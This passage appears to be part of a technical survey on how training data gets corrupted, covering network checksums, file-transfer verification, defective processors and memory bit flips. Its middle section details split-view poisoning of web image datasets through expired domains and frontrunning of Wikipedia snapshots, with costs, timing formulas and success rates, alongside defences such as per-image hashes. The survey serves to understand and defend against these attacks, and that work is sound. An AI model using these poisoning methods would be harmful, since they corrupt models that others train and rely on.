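To find the causes, Stone and Partridge compared damaged packets with the good copies that senders later retransmitted. Their software sorted the differences into nearly 100 patterns, and from these they identified a likely cause for about half of the errors. The causes ranged from faulty memory to bugs in TCP software. In his 2020 summary, Partridge locates most of the causes in the computers at either end, in routers (which pass packets between networks) and in middleboxes.

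Packets that fail the checksum do little harm, because the receiver discards them and the sender tries again. The danger is from damaged packets that pass. Stone and Partridge estimated that between one packet in 16 million and one in 10 billion is damaged but passes the checksum. A 10 TB text corpus fills about 7 billion packets, so copying it once would let through between 430 damaged packets and fewer than one. These measurements are more than 25 years old, and the range is too wide to be much use for planning.

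### The bad switch at Twitter

Jones describes a case at Twitter in which a faulty switch damaged packets. The checks discarded most of the damaged packets, which slowed the connection, but some got through and corrupt data reached memcache, a store that keeps frequently requested data in memory. After the team replaced the switch, the errors continued until someone cleared the cache. A damaged shard in a training machine's local copy would likewise remain after the network was repaired.

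Jones first suspected that a few damaged packets had matched their TCP checksums by chance. A few months later, Jones corrected this in *Corrupt data over TCP* (2016), because the team had found that Linux sometimes did not check the checksum at all. The bug affected containers, which are isolated environments for running programs on a shared machine. According to a bug report for Apache Mesos, a system that manages containers, the network hardware detects the bad checksum, but its driver passes the packet on so that the TCP software can check it again and drop it. As the packet enters the container, a virtual network device marks it as needing no check, so the TCP software delivers the damaged data without checking it.

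Pandurangan (2016), who wrote the fix with Jones, believed the developers had added this shortcut to save work on traffic between containers. The fix removed two lines of code.

On most days, no machine at Twitter received a packet with a bad TCP checksum, but while one switch was failing, about 10% of the packets that passed through it were corrupt. Network errors therefore cluster, as disk errors do.

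The blogger apenwarr (2008), in *The wonderful thing about*, describes a worse case, in which a network card damaged about nine packets in ten. File transfers still worked, at about a tenth of the card's normal speed. On average, nine damaged copies of a packet arrived for each good one, and each damaged copy had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the 16-bit checksum. So about one packet in 7,300 got through damaged, or one in every 11 MB of data. A 1 GB shard would have contained more than 90 damaged packets.

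Damage to a system's own messages can do more harm than damage to files. *TCP Checksums Are Not Enough* (Jones, 2008) discusses a long outage of Amazon's S3 storage service that was traced to single-bit corruption in messages between its parts.

Encrypted protocols catch many of the errors that the network's own checks miss. Jones points out that protocols such as TLS, which secures https web addresses, include cryptographic hashes, a far stronger check for damaged packets. But TLS protects the data only until it reaches the receiving program, so a fault can still damage the file as the program writes it to disk.

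### Checksum errors in whole files

Globus, a service that researchers use to move files between institutions, checks whole files as well as packets. Liu, Kettimuthu and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Geography Scientific Data Transferring Trends and Behavior*, analysed its logs from the start of 2014 to the start of 2018. Of 3,312,102 transfers with checking turned on, 27,251 (about 1 in 121) had at least one checksum error. The transfers had at least one error for every 1.26 TB moved. At that rate, copying the 63 TB of training text for Apertus would produce about 50 errors.

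Shannigrahi and Partridge cite this result as 1 in 121 file transfers delivering a file with the wrong checksum, which makes it sound worse than it was. The rate per file was much lower, because a Globus transfer contained about 2,700 files on average. Globus also repeats a transfer that fails the check, so a mismatch doesn't mean the user was left with a bad file.

Some of the mismatches arose because users edited files while Globus was copying them, and Liu and colleagues could not distinguish these cases from corruption. A later paper on Globus, *Design and Evaluation of a Simple Data Interface for Efficient Data Transfer* (2020), calls the figure of 1.26 TB "likely an over-estimate" for this reason. The published checksum can also be wrong. *An Assessment of Data Transfer Performance for Large-Scale Climate Data Analysis* (2017) reports two climate files that came with incorrect checksums,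 so the download script kept fetching them until someone noticed. Another file failed its first check and passed after a second download, as one would expect if the first copy was damaged in transit.

A later project at Colorado State University tried to measure network errors directly. Over nine months it sent 26 petabytes of known files between computers on public test networks and compared what arrived with the originals. One error per 1.26 TB would have meant about 20,000 errors, but the researchers had trouble collecting many and concluded that they would need to send exabytes (thousands of petabytes). Their interim results suggest that earlier reports had mixed file system failures with errors that TCP missed. If so, many of the genuine mismatches in the Globus logs probably came from storage at either end rather than the network. This is not conclusive, because the test networks may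 have had better equipment than the routes Globus users depend on.

### One bad file in 520 billion

Shannigrahi and Partridge also estimated how often a bad file would pass a 32-bit check on the whole file. They started from one damaged file in 121 transfers. A 32-bit check has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a damaged file has one chance in 4.3 billion of producing the expected one. The two rates multiply:

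121 × 4,294,967,296 ≈ 520 billion.

About one transfer in 520 billion would therefore deliver a bad file undetected. The paper cites a log from a large cloud provider in which users requested 10 million files from one server in two hours. At that rate, the server would send about 44 billion files a year and an undetected bad file roughly every 12 years.

The calculation assumes that errors are random, so that the checksum of a damaged file is effectively a random number. Real errors have patterns, and whether a check detects them depends on how the check works. A 32-bit CRC always detects a damaged stretch shorter than 32 bits, so the estimate is too pessimistic for small errors. The estimate could be far too optimistic for a 32-bit sum, which does not change when two of the numbers it adds are swapped. The starting figure of 1 in 121 is also doubtful, because it includes edited files.

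Even so, chance matches are a minor risk for one training corpus. If the estimate is right and the project checks every file, copying the roughly 2,800 shards of Apertus would have about a 1 in 190 million chance of leaving a bad shard undetected. A more serious problem is that the check may not read the copy on disk.

### Checking the cached copy

After a transfer, the receiving machine writes the file to disk, reads it back and computes its checksum. The checksum can match even when the disk holds a wrong block, because the machine may read a correct copy from the page cache instead. This can happen after a failed fsync call.

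In *Is End-to-End Integrity Verification Really End-to-End?*, Alhussen, Charyyev and Arslan tested integrity checks on five files, four of 1 to 5 GB and one of 20 GB. They damaged one random block of each file during the write to disk. One common method, which splits large files into blocks and checks each block while the next is being transferred, missed all five faults. Another method, which checks a whole file while the next file is being transferred, caught one.

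The researchers' own program, SIVA, waits to check a file until newer files should have pushed it out of memory. It caught all five faults and spent 11% more time on checksums than the block method. Five faults are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that the problem occurs in practice.

Waiting before the check works only if the cache fills up and the files are removed from it. On a machine like the one Kim and colleagues used, whose memory held the whole corpus, the files could stay in the cache indefinitely. An administrator can clear the cache before the check, which may slow down other programs, or the checking program can read the disk directly, which is also slow.

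Faster checking can let more errors through. *Fast Integrity Verification for High-Speed File Transfers* (2018) describes a method that avoids a second read at the source by computing each file's checksum during the transfer. If the receiver also computes its checksum from the incoming data, the check misses any errors that occur when the data is written to disk.

The cached copy can also be the wrong one. Partridge (2025) wrote in *TCP RTT Estimator*, a message to an internet history mailing list, that his team had found memory errors in disk caches.

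### Current practice at Globus

*Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (Zheng, Kordas and colleagues, 2025) describes the check that Globus now runs by default. The source machine computes an MD5 checksum as it reads the file. The destination writes the file to storage, reads it back and computes a second checksum. If the two differ, Globus records an error and repeats the transfer. An MD5 checksum has 128 bits, so a random error has practically no chance of going undetected, and the estimate of one bad file in 520 billion does not apply.

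Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which moving about a petabyte took 24 hours without checks and almost 31 hours with them. To reduce the delay for very large files, they split each file into chunks and check some chunks while transferring others. This resembles the block method that missed all the faults in Alhussen and colleagues' study. If the destination reads a chunk back soon after writing it, the data may come from memory instead of disk, unless the storage system forces a disk read.

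Automatic retries matter more as datasets grow. *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes of Climate Simulation* (2024) reports 4,086 network and file system faults across 3,881 Globus transfers. Only 1,069 transfers had faults, and a few had many. Globus recovered without interrupting the project.

Resending a whole file to fix a few wrong bytes can waste a lot of work. *Design and Modeling of a New File Transfer Architecture* (2025) proposes extra layers of checks inside the network and tests them with errors designed to get past several checks at once. With the usual checks, the sender had to transmit the whole file again, while the layered system detected and corrected the errors on the way. The experiment ran on a test network, and the system is not available as a service.

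Globus does not check for damage to files already in storage. If a disk fault or an intruder changes a shard before the transfer, the source computes its checksum from the changed shard, the destination receives the same bytes, and the two checksums match.

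## Web datasets whose linked content changes before download

Transfer checks miss changes at the source, which are a particular problem for image datasets that consist of links. The publisher supplies a list of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads whatever those addresses return that day. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could exploit this and what it would cost.

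### Why publishers share links

Publishers leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion images, which would take up several hundred terabytes. *DataComp* (2023) describes CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images with addresses and captions taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. CommonPool's creators downloaded the images to process them but released only a table of links, captions and other details. Anyone who wants to use CommonPool therefore has to scrape the web again, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out.

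The dataset's list of addresses and captions stays the same, but the images at those addresses can change. Suppose the list pairs an address with the caption "a red apple on a table". If the site's owner replaces the photograph with one of a dog, everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets a dog labelled as an apple, while earlier users still have the apple. Carlini and colleagues call this "split-view poisoning" when the change is deliberate, because the publisher and the later user get different content from the same address.

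Wikipedia instead publishes snapshots, complete copies of its articles made on a fixed schedule. Everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same text, so an attacker has to change an article before Wikipedia copies it. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

### The assumed attacker

The attacker in the study has little money and limited skill, but can change what a small number of addresses return. The attacker knows which addresses the dataset uses because the list is public, and has no inside information. The people who publish, maintain and download the dataset are honest and do not help the attacker. The attacker cannot edit the captions or labels, or add or remove links.

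Split-view poisoning also works only if users don't compare their downloads with the publisher's originals. Frontrunning requires that Wikipedia's editors take some time to notice a bad edit, since the attacker controls the article only until someone reverts it. The study leaves out methods that would make either attack easier, such as breaking into a website or tampering with an unencrypted connection.

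### Buying expired domains

A website's owner rents its domain name, such as example.com. If the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what its old addresses return. The new owner doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, because every later download gets the new content.

Carlini and colleagues measured how many images an attacker could take over in this way by looking up every domain in ten datasets. They did this from two data centres, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains held by squatters, who buy names to resell them, because these can be slow and expensive to buy. They then ranked the remaining domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control for $1,000.

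The table gives their results for six of the datasets. The number of images that $1,000 buys follows from the percentage and the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | The same in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
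| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |

Older datasets generally have more expired links, but an attacker can buy control of far more images for the same money in large recent ones. COYO-700M came out during the study, and even on its release day an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. The publishers had taken nearly a year to build the list, and some domains had lapsed in that time.

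An attacker could also have done damage with a much smaller budget. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M cost less than $60 a year.

These purchases can do harm only if people still download the lists. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, about 15 million a month. To exclude web crawlers and other visitors, they counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of a dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and if at least half of that address's requests to their domains were for that dataset. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They probably undercounted, because they missed anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses.

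To avoid damaging anyone's data, the researchers set their servers to answer every image request with "not found", so download programs skipped those images as they would have if the domain had still been expired. On each site, the researchers also posted a page explaining the study and offering to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody got in touch.

An attacker who controls only the images can still choose which captions to exploit. Carlini and colleagues picked ten labels, such as "apple", and for each one found 1,000 images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains available for purchase. The domains for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 images for each label with a single unrelated picture, then trained a model that matches images with text. The model assigned the chosen picture to the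 false label in 60% of cases. A second test used captions that LAION's metadata marked as unsafe, and an image filter flagged a harmless picture as indecent in about 90% of cases. Each target required replacing only about one image in 400,000.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes. A bad edit made at a random time would therefore rarely get into a snapshot. An attacker who knows when Wikipedia will copy an article can make a bad edit just beforehand. The snapshot then keeps the false text even if an editor corrects the live article minutes later.

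At the time of the study, Wikipedia started a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs divided up the articles and copied them in order of their ID numbers, which took nearly a day. Wikipedia published the start time, and the speed hardly changed from one snapshot to the next, so an attacker could estimate when each article's turn would come:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of the last snapshot)

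If the last snapshot began at 08:00 and reached an article at 14:20, the attacker should expect the next one, which begins at 09:00, to reach it at 15:20.

Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, but not the time at which it copied each article into a snapshot. The copying must have happened between the last edit that the snapshot includes and the first one that it leaves out. These edits may be days apart for a single article, but the copying programs work through the articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the gap. Carlini and colleagues could place past copying times to within 27 minutes on average, and their predictions for the next snapshot were mostly within another 30 minutes.

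An attacker therefore needs a false edit to last about an hour. Carlini and colleagues considered it unethical to test this with real edits, so they searched 18 months of Wikipedia's history for comments that marked a reversion. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker who edits too early risks a reversion, but waiting too long means missing the snapshot. They estimated that with the best timing, 6.5% of false edits to English articles would get into the snapshot. This figure assumes a single attempt on each article. It is cautious because it counts an edit as too late if the article could already have been copied, and as reverted if editors undid it before the latest time the article could have been copied.

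The 6.5% figure is better read as the chance that an attack on one article succeeds, which an attacker could improve by trying again after each reversion. Nobody could realistically poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because its administrators would block an account that made so many bad edits. Smaller editions are often easier targets, because their snapshots take less time and have more predictable timing. Across 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

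A hash of the snapshot would not help, because the false text is already in the file when Wikipedia computes the hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order, so that an attacker cannot predict when an article will be copied. If the copying took 24 hours and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to revert a bad edit, this would protect about 90% of articles from a single edit. Wikipedia could also hold the snapshot back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors would catch 90% of bad edits in that time, compared with 50% in five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but in May 2025 the NSA and its partner agencies still described the snapshots as being taken at known times.

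### The cost of a hash for each image

Split-view poisoning has a simple remedy. The publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each image while building the list and publishes the hash next to the link. The user's download program hashes the image it receives and discards it if the two hashes differ. This reliably catches any image that an attacker substitutes after the publisher has computed the hash, but not one that was already poisoned when the publisher downloaded it.

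A hash also changes when a website resizes an image, compresses it again or replaces it with a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on CC3M, for which they had the images from 2018. Of the original 3.3 million, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those had the same hash. A user who checks hashes would therefore keep a third of the original dataset, compared with 88% without the check.

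The check would discard 1.8 million changed images from CC3M to guard against an attacker who, with $1,000, could have controlled about 2,600. The loss would probably also be uneven. If a large photo site recompresses its whole library, the check removes all of that site's images from the dataset, along with whatever subjects the site specialised in.

A perceptual hash is more tolerant, because it stays the same or nearly the same when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M includes one for each image. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the hash mainly helps to identify harmless changes. A download program could instead reject a changed image only if its domain also had a new owner. That would keep most of the harmlessly changed images, but it would miss images replaced by an attacker who had broken into a site.

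### Which datasets and tools check hashes

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes, a common kind of cryptographic hash: CC3M, the related Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION-5B already had hashes, but only of the addresses and captions, which did not protect the images. CommonPool includes a SHA-256 hash for each image, which the *DataComp* paper calls a "safeguard for data poisoning". Three other datasets that appeared after the study became public (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) did not include hashes.

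Publishing hashes helps only if the download program checks the downloaded files against them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older datasets of faces, already included hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

Most people who download the larger lists use a free program called *img2dataset*, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests in the study. Carlini and colleagues added an option that checks SHA-256 hashes. According to the documentation for version 1.47.0, current in October 2026, the program computes a hash of every image by default but compares it with the published one only if the user turns on checking. The documentation recommends this for users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images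 are still good. With the default settings, the program therefore records what arrived, which could help an investigator later, but does not reject images that have changed.

Reviewers for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset from the previous decade lacked them. CommonPool is an exception, but the objection is still weak because a check doesn't stop an attack if users leave it off. Carlini and colleagues also admitted that there was a good reason to leave the check off, and that LAION-400M's publishers had made the hashes optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

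### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out a split-view attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now returned different images. Among CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one whose new content looked different. It belonged to a squatter who returned an advertisement for every image request. This was probably not an attempt to poison a model, but anyone who downloaded CC3M would have received advertisements paired with the captions of the missing photographs. When they compared exact hashes, they found two more domains, but both still had their original owners, who had let the registration lapse temporarily and recompressed the images.

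The search of LAION-400M found no attack either, but it was much less thorough. By August 2022, nine months after the release, 183 million images had changed, according to the model the researchers used for comparison. These images were on 4.2 million domains, and the researchers examined only a few thousand of those domains, or around 0.1%. They could easily have missed an attack that replaced 1,000 images on a few small domains.

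As of October 2026, no confirmed case of split-view poisoning or frontrunning against a training dataset appears to be public. The NSA guidance calls both methods viable threats, but it bases this on the research and names no incident. An investigator could at least search Wikipedia's public edit history for false edits made shortly before a snapshot. Link lists leave no comparable record, because an attacker can serve a false image for a few weeks and then let the domain expire again.

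## Defective processors that write wrong data

A downloaded image that matches the publisher's hash has arrived intact, but projects rarely train on files exactly as they arrive. A processor first decompresses the files, filters them and converts them into the form that the training program reads. A processor error at any of these steps produces a wrong record, and the disks and networks that later handle the record cannot detect the error. In the best-documented case, a defective processor at Facebook, now Meta, caused files to go missing from a database.

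### The missing files at Meta

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) explains that Facebook compressed files that nobody was reading and decompressed them on request, using Spark, a system that divides a large job among many machines. Before decompressing a file, the program computed its size and continued only if the result was greater than zero, since a file with contents cannot have a size of zero.

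On one machine, this calculation sometimes returned 0 for a file that was not empty. The program then left the file out of the output database, and nothing reported an error. The loss was discovered only when an application that kept its own list of files could not find some of them. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale*, a shorter account of the same case, adds that the fault could also produce files of the wrong size, cut off without an end-of-file marker.

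The size calculation used a standard function for raising a number to a power. This function computes xʸ as 2 to the power of (y × log₂ x). For 1.1⁵³ it should work out

53 × log₂ 1.1 ≈ 7.288, and then 2^7.288 ≈ 156.2,

and the program should keep the whole number, 156. The defective processor gave 0. The table shows its results for several powers of 1.1, without the fractions.

| Calculation | Correct result | Result on the defective processor |
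|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁻³ | 0 | 1 |
| 1.1³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1⁶⁸ | 652 | 0 |
| 1.1⁷⁸ | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 26,854 | 32,809 |

An engineer who tried the function on 1.1⁵² and 1.1⁷⁸ would have concluded that it worked. The check for empty files would not have caught every error, because the wrong result 32,809 is a plausible file size.

When engineers reran the job on a cluster, the failures occurred only some of the time, presumably because the affected files did not always go to the same machine. To find the source, several teams turned on detailed logging at every step on every machine, which led them to a single computer whose system logs showed nothing wrong.

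The fault was still sporadic on that computer because the program ran on several processor cores at once. (A core is a part of a processor that can run a program on its own.) When the engineers restricted the program to one core at a time, they found that core 59 gave the same wrong answers each time for certain inputs.

They then had to find the failing instruction. The program was written in Scala, which the computer translates into machine instructions only as the program runs, so their usual debugging tool could not step through it. Instead, they had the software print the translated instructions, which came to 430,000 lines. They removed everything the error did not depend on, which left a 60-line program that still failed, and stepped through it to find the faulty instruction. Tests based on this program then exposed more defective machines.

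### Why a chip repeats its mistakes

A processor contains billions of transistors, and each calculation depends on only some of them. Dixit and colleagues describe one kind of defect that makes a signal arrive at the wrong time. The processor's clock allows a fixed time for each step, so if a signal is late, the circuit continues with the wrong value.

A circuit that adds 4-bit numbers shows why such a fault depends on the data. Suppose the connection that carries a 1 into the leftmost position is slow. Adding 1 to 0100 (4) needs no carry, so the circuit gives 0101 (5). Adding 1 to 0111 (7) should carry a 1 all the way to the left and give 1000 (8), but if the last carry arrives late, the result is 0000. Engineers can find the fault only by testing a sum that needs that carry. A modern processor adds 64-bit numbers, and there are too many pairs of them to test.

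Temperature matters because heat usually slows a circuit down, so a signal that arrives just in time on a cool chip may be late on a hot one. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud and found that some faults appeared only under particular conditions, such as a certain temperature or a heavy workload. They propose testing processors regularly and limiting their temperature.

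Chips can also develop faults with age. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), another paper from Meta, lists age and changes in temperature among the factors that bring out silent errors. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. A quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared around a year later. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that intensive use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of some circuits. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made them more and more often.

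The defect stays in the chip, so the same calculation under the same conditions is likely to fail again, though how often varies between chips. When Zheng and colleagues repeatedly ran the work that had first exposed each fault, some GPUs made the error every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

A particle of radiation that strikes a chip can flip a bit without damaging the circuit, so repeating the calculation will normally give the correct result. Such flips can happen on any chip, whereas a defect causes repeated errors on one. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these flips in stored data, but much of a processor's arithmetic has no equivalent protection.

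Repeating a calculation is therefore a good check for a radiation error but a poor one for a defect. A second run on core 59 would have given 0 for 1.1⁵³ again, and the matching answers would have made the result look reliable.

### How common defective chips are

Meta reported in 2025 that silent corruption affects about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for bit flips from radiation. Meta gives no time period for either figure, so the comparison is rough.

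Google's data are more detailed. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips prove defective over their lifetime, at least ten times the published industry targets. Test escapes are defective chips that pass the manufacturer's tests. Many of the defective chips crash or trigger an alarm, but around 1,000 in every million chips can silently produce wrong results.

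The table compares these figures with Alibaba's.

| Source | What it counts | Chips per million | Range between types of chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues (Google) | All test escapes | about 5,000 | – |
| Mitra and colleagues (Google) | Chips that silently corrupt data | about 1,000 | 318 to 1,857 |
| Meta | Devices with silent corruption | about 1,000 | – |
| Wang and colleagues (Alibaba) | Processors with silent corruption | 361 | 8 to 929 |

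Differences in testing may explain part of the gap between Google's and Alibaba's figures. Google calls its counts by chip type a lower bound because its tests cannot cover every calculation, and Wang and colleagues also found faults that their tests had missed. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from Google, called defective cores "mercurial" and put their number at a few per several thousand machines. Wang and colleagues consider that rate consistent with their own result.

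These figures measure how many chips are defective. Mitra and colleagues measured how often a defective chip makes an error. They tested processors already known to corrupt data and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one about every 51 days. For defective machine-learning accelerators, they added checks to thousands of real training jobs, covering 1% of the running time. The median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one about every 45 days.

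One error in 51 days is frequent compared with errors caused by radiation. Dixit and colleagues cite an IBM design target of 114 silent errors per billion hours for its Power4 systems. The rate for Google's defective processors is about 7,000 times higher.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean for preparing a dataset. If one processor in a thousand is defective and a project uses 1,000 processors chosen at random, the chance that at least one is defective is

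1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

At the median rate, that processor would have about a 4% chance of producing a wrong output during a two-day job. Both numbers are only a guide. Companies remove the defective chips they find, which lowers the first number, and a core like the one at Meta can fail every time it receives a certain input. The number of damaged records therefore depends largely on whether the data contain values that trigger the defect.

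Companies often find defective processors only after they have been in use. For one widely used type of server, Google found 12% of the defective machines by testing before deployment, 29% by testing deployed machines, and 49% by investigating suspicious events. Checks built into the software of important services found the other 10%. Alibaba, by contrast, found about 90% of its defective processors in three rounds of tests before production. Some of the others passed several later rounds before they failed.

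Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective chips to their manufacturers, choosing those most likely to be worth studying. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the returned chips.

### Wrong records with valid checksums

A defective processor has many chances to do lasting damage while training data is being prepared, because almost every record passes through several calculations and the project saves the result. Suppose the correct token for a word is 1,000 and a faulty core produces 1,001. The program writes 1,001 to the shard and then computes the shard's checksum. The checksum will match in every later scrub and file transfer, because the number was already wrong when the checksum was computed. A cryptographic hash or digital signature made at that point would also match the wrong record, so it matters when a project computes its hashes.

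A hash of the original text can show that the tokeniser received the right text, but it can't be used to check the tokens, which are different data with a different hash. To find an error in the tokens, someone has to convert them back into text or tokenise the document again.

*Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about cloud services. Alibaba Cloud requires its developers to verify customers' data with checksums after every read or write, but these checks miss errors that a processor makes while updating the data. The paper's program, also called Orthrus, repeats selected operations on a different core and compares the results. In tests with artificial faults, it detected 87% of the corruptions with one core set aside for checking and 96% with four, and slowed the applications by about 4%.

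A project could use the same method on a sample of its documents, preferably with the second run on a different machine. Wang and colleagues found that in about half of the faulty processors, the defect affected every core, sometimes because the same component was defective in each one. Two cores on the same chip might then make the same mistake.

As with deliberate deletion, missing records can be hard to notice. Facebook discovered its loss because an application had a list of the files that should have existed. A program that filters web pages for quality may discard most of them, and nobody knows beforehand exactly how many should remain. If a defective core gives a good page a score of 0, the program discards it along with the bad pages.

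The losses may also follow a pattern. Uncompressed images with the same dimensions and format usually have the same file size. If a core miscalculates that size as 0, it could discard every such image it receives while processing all the others correctly. Satellite pictures or medical scans from a single source often share one file size, so the dataset could lose much of one subject without showing damage that looks random.

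There is some direct evidence that defective processors can damage the kinds of data that text preparation uses. One of Alibaba's processors, in which all 16 cores were defective, failed tests of string manipulation and of arithmetic on large whole numbers. Its errors affected individual bytes and 32-bit integers. Wang and colleagues found that errors in floating-point numbers mostly changed the less significant digits, so these errors may matter less for training data.

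A faulty processor can also make intact data fail a checksum test. At Alibaba, a storage program kept reporting that customers' data did not match their checksums. After weeks of work, engineers found that one processor sometimes miscalculated the checksum. In a second case, a defect in how cores shared data sometimes caused one part of a program to receive data with the wrong checksum. Someone who finds a mismatch in a training shard should therefore repeat the check on another machine before replacing the file.

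When a company finds a defective processor, it also needs to know which data the processor wrote. Meta's scheduled tests take 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines, so a processor that fails one may have been making errors for up to two months. A faster program, which runs short tests alongside normal work, covers the machines in days. A project that has recorded which machine produced each shard can rebuild only the suspect shards from the original files; otherwise it may have to process the whole dataset again.

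### Faults during training

Three recent studies of silent corruption in language-model training examine the training computation, so none measures how many training records defective chips damage. They do show how the same kind of hardware fault behaves under a real workload and how easily engineers can overlook it.

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy machine, using software that made healthy machines produce identical results. In a single training step, the errors changed the gradients by at most 5.1% of their overall size. When models were trained from scratch, their losses (the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce) were almost identical to those on the healthy machine, but their weights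 gradually diverged from those on the healthy machine.

The effects were usually mild when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to answer multiple-choice questions. Models trained on faulty machines gave different answers from the healthy machine's model no more often than a model trained on the same data in a different order did. However, on one faulty machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%. The study used single machines and fairly short training runs, so the results may not apply to a cluster of thousands of machines.

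Xia and colleagues created faults artificially, so they could control them more precisely. They altered 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small models and left the stored training data unchanged. When the faults occurred during prediction, the largest immediate jumps in the loss mostly faded, and the faults with the most lasting effects barely changed the loss at first.

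Reports from large training projects suggest that such faults occur regularly. Altenbernd and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one disruption every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and six incidents at Meta during 54 days of training Llama 3. These figures include only disruptions that the companies noticed and attributed to silent corruption, so the true number of faults may be higher.

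At ByteDance, standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved model. The loss jumped in at least six of the runs, at different steps, while other runs went smoothly. A software bug would normally have made the loss jump at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. To find such faults, the researchers replay the exact training work that failed, with the same input data, and compare the results between GPUs. ByteDance has used this method to deal with 40 incidents.

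In another of ByteDance's cases, the training program divided each token number by the size of the vocabulary and kept the remainder, which should have guaranteed a valid token. A GPU computed the remainder incorrectly, and the program crashed when it looked up a token that did not exist. If the wrong result had been a valid token, training would have continued with the wrong word, even though the shard on disk still held the right one.

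## Bit flips in memory, accidental and induced

A token number that a processor computed correctly can still change while it sits in memory. Main memory and accelerator memory both store each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks. To compensate, the memory is refreshed regularly, which means that each cell is read and its full charge restored. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 64 milliseconds as the typical time between refreshes for DDR3 and DDR4, two common kinds of main memory. If too much charge leaks before a refresh, the refresh reads the wrong value and writes that value back, so the error remains until a program writes new data to the cell.

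Leakage can change a given cell in only one direction. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) explain in *GPUHammer* that memory chips contain "true cells" and "anti cells". In a true cell, a full capacitor means 1, so leakage can only turn a 1 into a 0. Anti cells use the opposite encoding, so leakage can only turn a 0 into a 1.

### What ECC repairs and what it only detects

A common form of ECC can correct one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. A block of four data bits shows how. Suppose it holds the class label 3, which is 0011 in binary. The memory controller puts these four bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and fills positions 1, 2 and 4 with check bits. It sets each check bit so that a certain group of positions contains an even number of 1s:

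- group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
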